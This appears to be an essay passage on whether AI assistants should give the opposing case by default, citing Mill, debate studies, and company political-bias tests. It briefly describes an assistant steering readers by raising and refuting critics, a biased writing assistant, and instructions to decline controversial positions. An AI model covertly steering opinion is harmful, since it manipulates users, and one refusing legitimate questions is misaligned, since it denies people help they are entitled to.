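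A public panel could help choose the questions, but its membership would affect the list. OpenAI's panel of raters was international, yet everyone on it had to be able to read English. The majority of any panel may also fail to see that its assumptions are open to dispute, so it would make sense to let a few members add a question without a vote.

The designer also has to decide which view the assistant should oppose. Reboot Foundation's *Pressure Testing Prompt* (2026), a set of instructions for an AI, has it ask for the user's position and then build the strongest argument against it. This would help the vet's clients but do little for the woman of 25, who thinks she should enter a convent and already hears arguments against it from everybody she knows. To weaken the influence of prevailing opinion, an assistant has to oppose the majority's view or its own default answer, whichever side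 the user is on.

Reboot Foundation sensibly instructs the AI to give the argument that a thoughtful, well-informed advocate would make. But it also tells the AI to seek clarification or decline if a position is unsafe, highly sensitive or controversial. Taken literally, that would exclude many of the questions on which Mill most wanted to hear opponents.

Finally, the opposing case needs enough space to make its argument. If space were allotted by popularity, an argument against dairy farming with 3% public support would get nine words of a 300-word answer, which is about enough to say "Some people object to dairy farming on moral grounds." Equal space would often be too much on questions with several serious answers. A simpler rule is to give the argument only the length it needs to reach its main point.

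### One question, three defaults

Suppose the vet asks whether it is wrong to keep cows for milk. An assistant that follows the majority might reply:

> Most people think dairy farming is acceptable if farmers look after the cows well. Good farms give them space, clean bedding and regular hoof care, and treat illness early. If the calves worry you, you could look for farms that house them in pairs and feed them plenty of milk. Some people object to dairy farming on moral grounds.

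An assistant that surveys both sides might reply:

> Supporters of dairy farming say that milk is nutritious, that dairy farming keeps rural families in work and that good farmers care for their animals. Critics object to separating calves from their mothers and to the environmental damage. Your view will depend on how you weigh animal welfare against human needs.

Under an opposing-case default, the reply might be:

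> Most people consider dairy farming acceptable as long as farmers look after the cows well. The strongest case against it is that good care doesn't solve the main problem. A cow gives milk because she has had a calf, so farmers have her calve about once a year, and most take the calf away within a day or so. Many male calves become veal or beef. Farmers usually send the cow to slaughter by about age six, though she could have lived to 20. A kind farmer can't easily stop these practices, because a farm that lets calves drink most of the milk and keeps old cows until they die will struggle to make money. So anyone who defends dairy farming has to defend them for the sake of a food that most people in rich countries could do without. Some former dairy farmers make this case from experience.

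The vet learns from the majority's answer that opponents exist. He learns from the survey what they object to, but not why better farming would fail to satisfy them. The survey's last sentence could also end an answer about almost any use of animals. The opposing case gives him a claim he can check, that dairy farms can't be both kind to their animals and solvent. He could look for farms that leave calves with their mothers and still make a living, and a few exist. If he found that such farms could feed a country, he would have a new reason for accepting dairy farming.

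The opposing-case answer gives the case for milk only one sentence. That hardly matters to a vet in a dairy town, who has heard the rest all his life. But a student who grew up in a vegan household would get a lopsided answer from the same rule, because it opposes the majority view in her country rather than the one in her home.

The vet's neighbours would see none of the three answers, because they ask for a week of menus. Adding the case against milk to those menus would be moralising, and they would probably resent it. Giving the opposing case by default works when someone asks a question, so it can do little about beliefs people hold too firmly to ask about.

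### Whether hearing the other side helps

The clearest evidence of benefits comes from research on debate as a way to judge experts. In these experiments, a judge answers a question about a story they can't read. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had judges hear either a single expert who had read the story and argued for a wrong answer half the time, or two such experts who argued for rival answers. Judges were right 74% of the time with the single expert and 84% with the debate. Those experts were people. When Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they heard no arguments.

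One side in every such debate defended a wrong answer, so an opposing case can help people find the truth even when nobody believes that case. This counts somewhat against Mill's insistence on sincerity. But each question had a correct answer in the story, and the debaters could quote the text to prove a point, whereas the vet has no text that settles whether milk is worth a calf's distress.

Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) came closer to giving the opposing case by default. They gave groups an AI's recommendation for a joint decision and added a devil's advocate powered by a language model. When the devil's advocate argued against the recommendation, they found evidence that groups could better judge when to rely on the AI. In Asch's experiments, a single ally who dissented from the majority similarly made it easier for people to trust their own eyes.

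Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large survey experiments to test whether opposing arguments make people more extreme. They found no such backlash, and people generally moved a little towards the evidence they read. Backlash had once seemed likely. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students with firm views on the death penalty one study supporting each side. The students found fault with the study they disliked and said afterwards that they held their original view more strongly. The later experiments deserve more weight because Lord and colleagues relied on students' own reports of how they had changed. Mill expected open argument to harden committed partisans and benefit calmer bystanders.

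In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found a simpler remedy that helped, which was to ask people whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. Asking people to be fair and unbiased did not make them so. An assistant could ask the woman's parents whether they would worry as much if she were leaving her job to start a business.

These experiments measured accuracy, opinions or decision quality within a single session. Mill mainly hoped that people would come to know why they believed what they believed, which is a slower change. To test for it, researchers would have to check months later whether people who had used an opposing-case default could explain their own view and their opponents' view better than people who had not.

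### What developers promise

Developers' rules currently favour balance over opposition. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has trained its models on since early 2024. In one, Claude says that it is not its place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives". This is a reasonable way to stop a company lecturing its customers, but Mill asked teachers to do nearly the opposite.

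AI companies' rules have also favoured popular views. Willison (2024) reports in *The Claude 3 system prompt, explained* that Anthropic told the model to help express views "held by a significant number of people", even those it disagreed with, and then to discuss broader perspectives. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes a similar phrase from OpenAI's rules, under which the model should give a fair account of "significant viewpoints from reliable sources". Both rules protect the views of large minorities fairly well, but they protect a small minority's view only if it counts as significant.

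OpenAI has made its balance rule comparatively hard to override. Tone can adapt to hints from the user, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override objectivity. OpenAI also promises never to deliberately compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT. It says it won't let personalisation override such principles either, so ChatGPT shouldn't start giving the vet one-sided answers just because it remembers what he thinks. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude switch balance off, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice.

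### What the tests measure

Anthropic published its test in November 2025, while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) pointed out. The test uses prompt pairs like those in the Energy Department's rules, such as requests to argue for the Democrats' health policy and for the Republicans'. Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Claude scored whether a model helped both sides equally well (even-handedness) and, separately, whether its answers acknowledged the other side (opposing perspectives).

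| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not in the top four |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not in the top four |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

The two columns measure different things, so a model that scores high for even-handedness may still not present the opposing case to a user. A model could score 100% by writing a forceful essay for each side without mentioning an objection in either, and each user would see only one of the essays. Gemini came first on even-handedness but was not among the four models that most often acknowledged the other side. The low figures in the second column are not necessarily failures, because many of the prompts asked for persuasive essays, jokes or stories, where people don't expect a counterargument.

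Comparisons between companies need some caution because Anthropic tested its own models with their usual hidden instructions, which by then included rules on even-handedness, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini with no hidden instructions. It also acknowledges that the test covers mainly American politics and only one reply at a time. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the newer Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%, so the test can no longer show much improvement.

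As graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic rightly takes this as a sign of consistency, but models with similar training may also overlook the same slant. The two models also sometimes disagreed about what counts as help. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was pleasant and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

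*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five versions each, from liberal and angry to conservative and angry. Some are about private life, such as whether young mothers are happy. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors. Angry liberal questions biased the answers more than angry conservative ones did.

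OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show any political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is weak evidence about the ones that do. If ChatGPT sent a billion replies a day, 0.01% would still be 100,000. More importantly, the test counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". A menu full of milk would pass, and so might the majority's answer to the vet, if the grader thought his objection too marginal to count. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* also objects that none of the five faults concerns accuracy.

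Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which people overwhelmingly saw a left-wing slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the instructions made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the results. But trust is a poor measure of what Mill wanted, because an answer that leaves out an objection may still seem neutral to people who have never heard that objection.

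### Settled facts

An assistant that always presented an opposing case could make settled facts look doubtful. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how a panel of economists had voted on various questions. Some also read a comment from each side, and they were worse at telling near-unanimity from division, even though they had seen the votes. So an assistant can't fully correct false balance by adding that 97% of experts reject the opposing case.

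Mill exempted geometry from his demand that people hear the opposing case, because in geometry there is nothing to say on the wrong side. In science he wanted people to learn why the rival theory fails, as chemists can explain why they no longer believe in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. An assistant asked whether vaccines cause autism should therefore explain what made people suspect it and how later research ruled it out. The refutation belongs in the answer because evidence has settled the question. Whether milk is worth a calf's distress is a moral question, and refuting either answer would only be giving the assistant's opinion. Many questions have both factual and moral parts, which the assistant would have to treat differently within one reply.

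### A tame opponent

The same system would write both the favoured answer and the case against it, so it might make the opposing case too weak, which could be worse than giving none. McGuire and Papageorgis found that people resisted a later attack on their beliefs better after seeing objections along with their refutations. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine made from a weakened virus. An assistant that gave the vet's neighbours a weak argument against dairy farming and then answered it could leave them less open to a stronger one.

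A model's first answer is often not the best it can produce, so a developer could have the assistant draft several opposing cases and keep the best. The assistant could also get the case from a different company's model. Researchers at Anthropic gave a range of models over 300,000 invented situations in which two values conflicted, and at least two models behaved meaningfully differently in more than 220,000 of them. In over 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed. The researchers designed the situations to force a choice, so models may agree more in ordinary use, but their opinions are evidently not all the same.

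The people who hold a view are the best judges of how well the case for it has been made. Anthropic says Claude should be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side in terms that side would recognise and support. A developer could check this by asking nuns to rate Claude's case for convents and vegans to rate its case against milk. Anthropic's published scores come from models instead. Collecting believers' ratings on thousands of topics would be slow and expensive, but a few hundred ratings would show whether Claude was making the opposing case too weakly.

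### Balance that persuades

An answer can mention both sides and still push the reader towards one. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of persuasion research found that messages that raised an opposing argument and refuted it were slightly more persuasive than messages that ignored it, while messages that raised it without refuting it were slightly less persuasive. A developer who wanted an assistant to defend the majority's view could therefore do this quite well by having it present a critic's argument and then refute it.

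Giving the opposing case by default could also create pressure towards minority opinions. Assistants persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, and most of the opposing-case answer to the vet is an attack on dairy farming. If millions of people read it, some would change their minds, and a company would have moved public opinion towards a minority view it had selected. Mill's preference for encouraging minority opinions partly justifies the default, since the majority has plenty of other advocates. But he was thinking of a public in which many people argue, not of one firm deciding which dissenters everyone should hear. It would help if the assistant said plainly that it was giving one side, as the sample answer does, and if the company published the rule. But labels may not be enough, because warnings did not protect people from the biased writing assistant.

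### Readers who stop reading

People asking for help with a decision may not want an essay against it. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, a devil's advocate usually did not make the work feel substantially harder, but participants did not encounter it every day for a year. People who see an opposing case under every answer will learn to skip it, as they skip cookie notices. Dissent could then become a "mere formal profession", as Mill, quoted by Blasi, said of uncontested doctrines.

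This is a good argument for using the rule sparingly. The case against dairy farming above is about 150 words, which most people can read in under a minute, and the vet would need to read it only once. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could avoid repeating it. Hiding the case behind a button would save more time, but it would turn the default back into an offer, which people already sure of their opinion would have little reason to accept.

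### More than two sides

Both companies' tests arrange opinion along a line from American liberals to American conservatives. Views on dairy farming don't fit on that line, since most people in both parties drink milk. Even a good case against dairy farming can narrow the question, because the vet may not want to abolish it. He might think farmers should leave calves with their mothers for several months and charge more for the milk. That view answers his original worry more directly than defending or abolishing dairy farming would, but a choice between those two positions leaves it out.

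Mill wanted a hearing for "every opinion which embodies any fraction of the truth", which is far more than one reply can hold. An assistant could choose the objection that bears on the weakest point in its own answer, rather than the one with an organised movement behind it. It could also give different objections to different people. If every user got the same opposing case, the country would have one standard opinion about milk and one standard objection to it. Varying the objections would give some users a weaker argument than others, but the vet and his wife might then have different ones to discuss over dinner.
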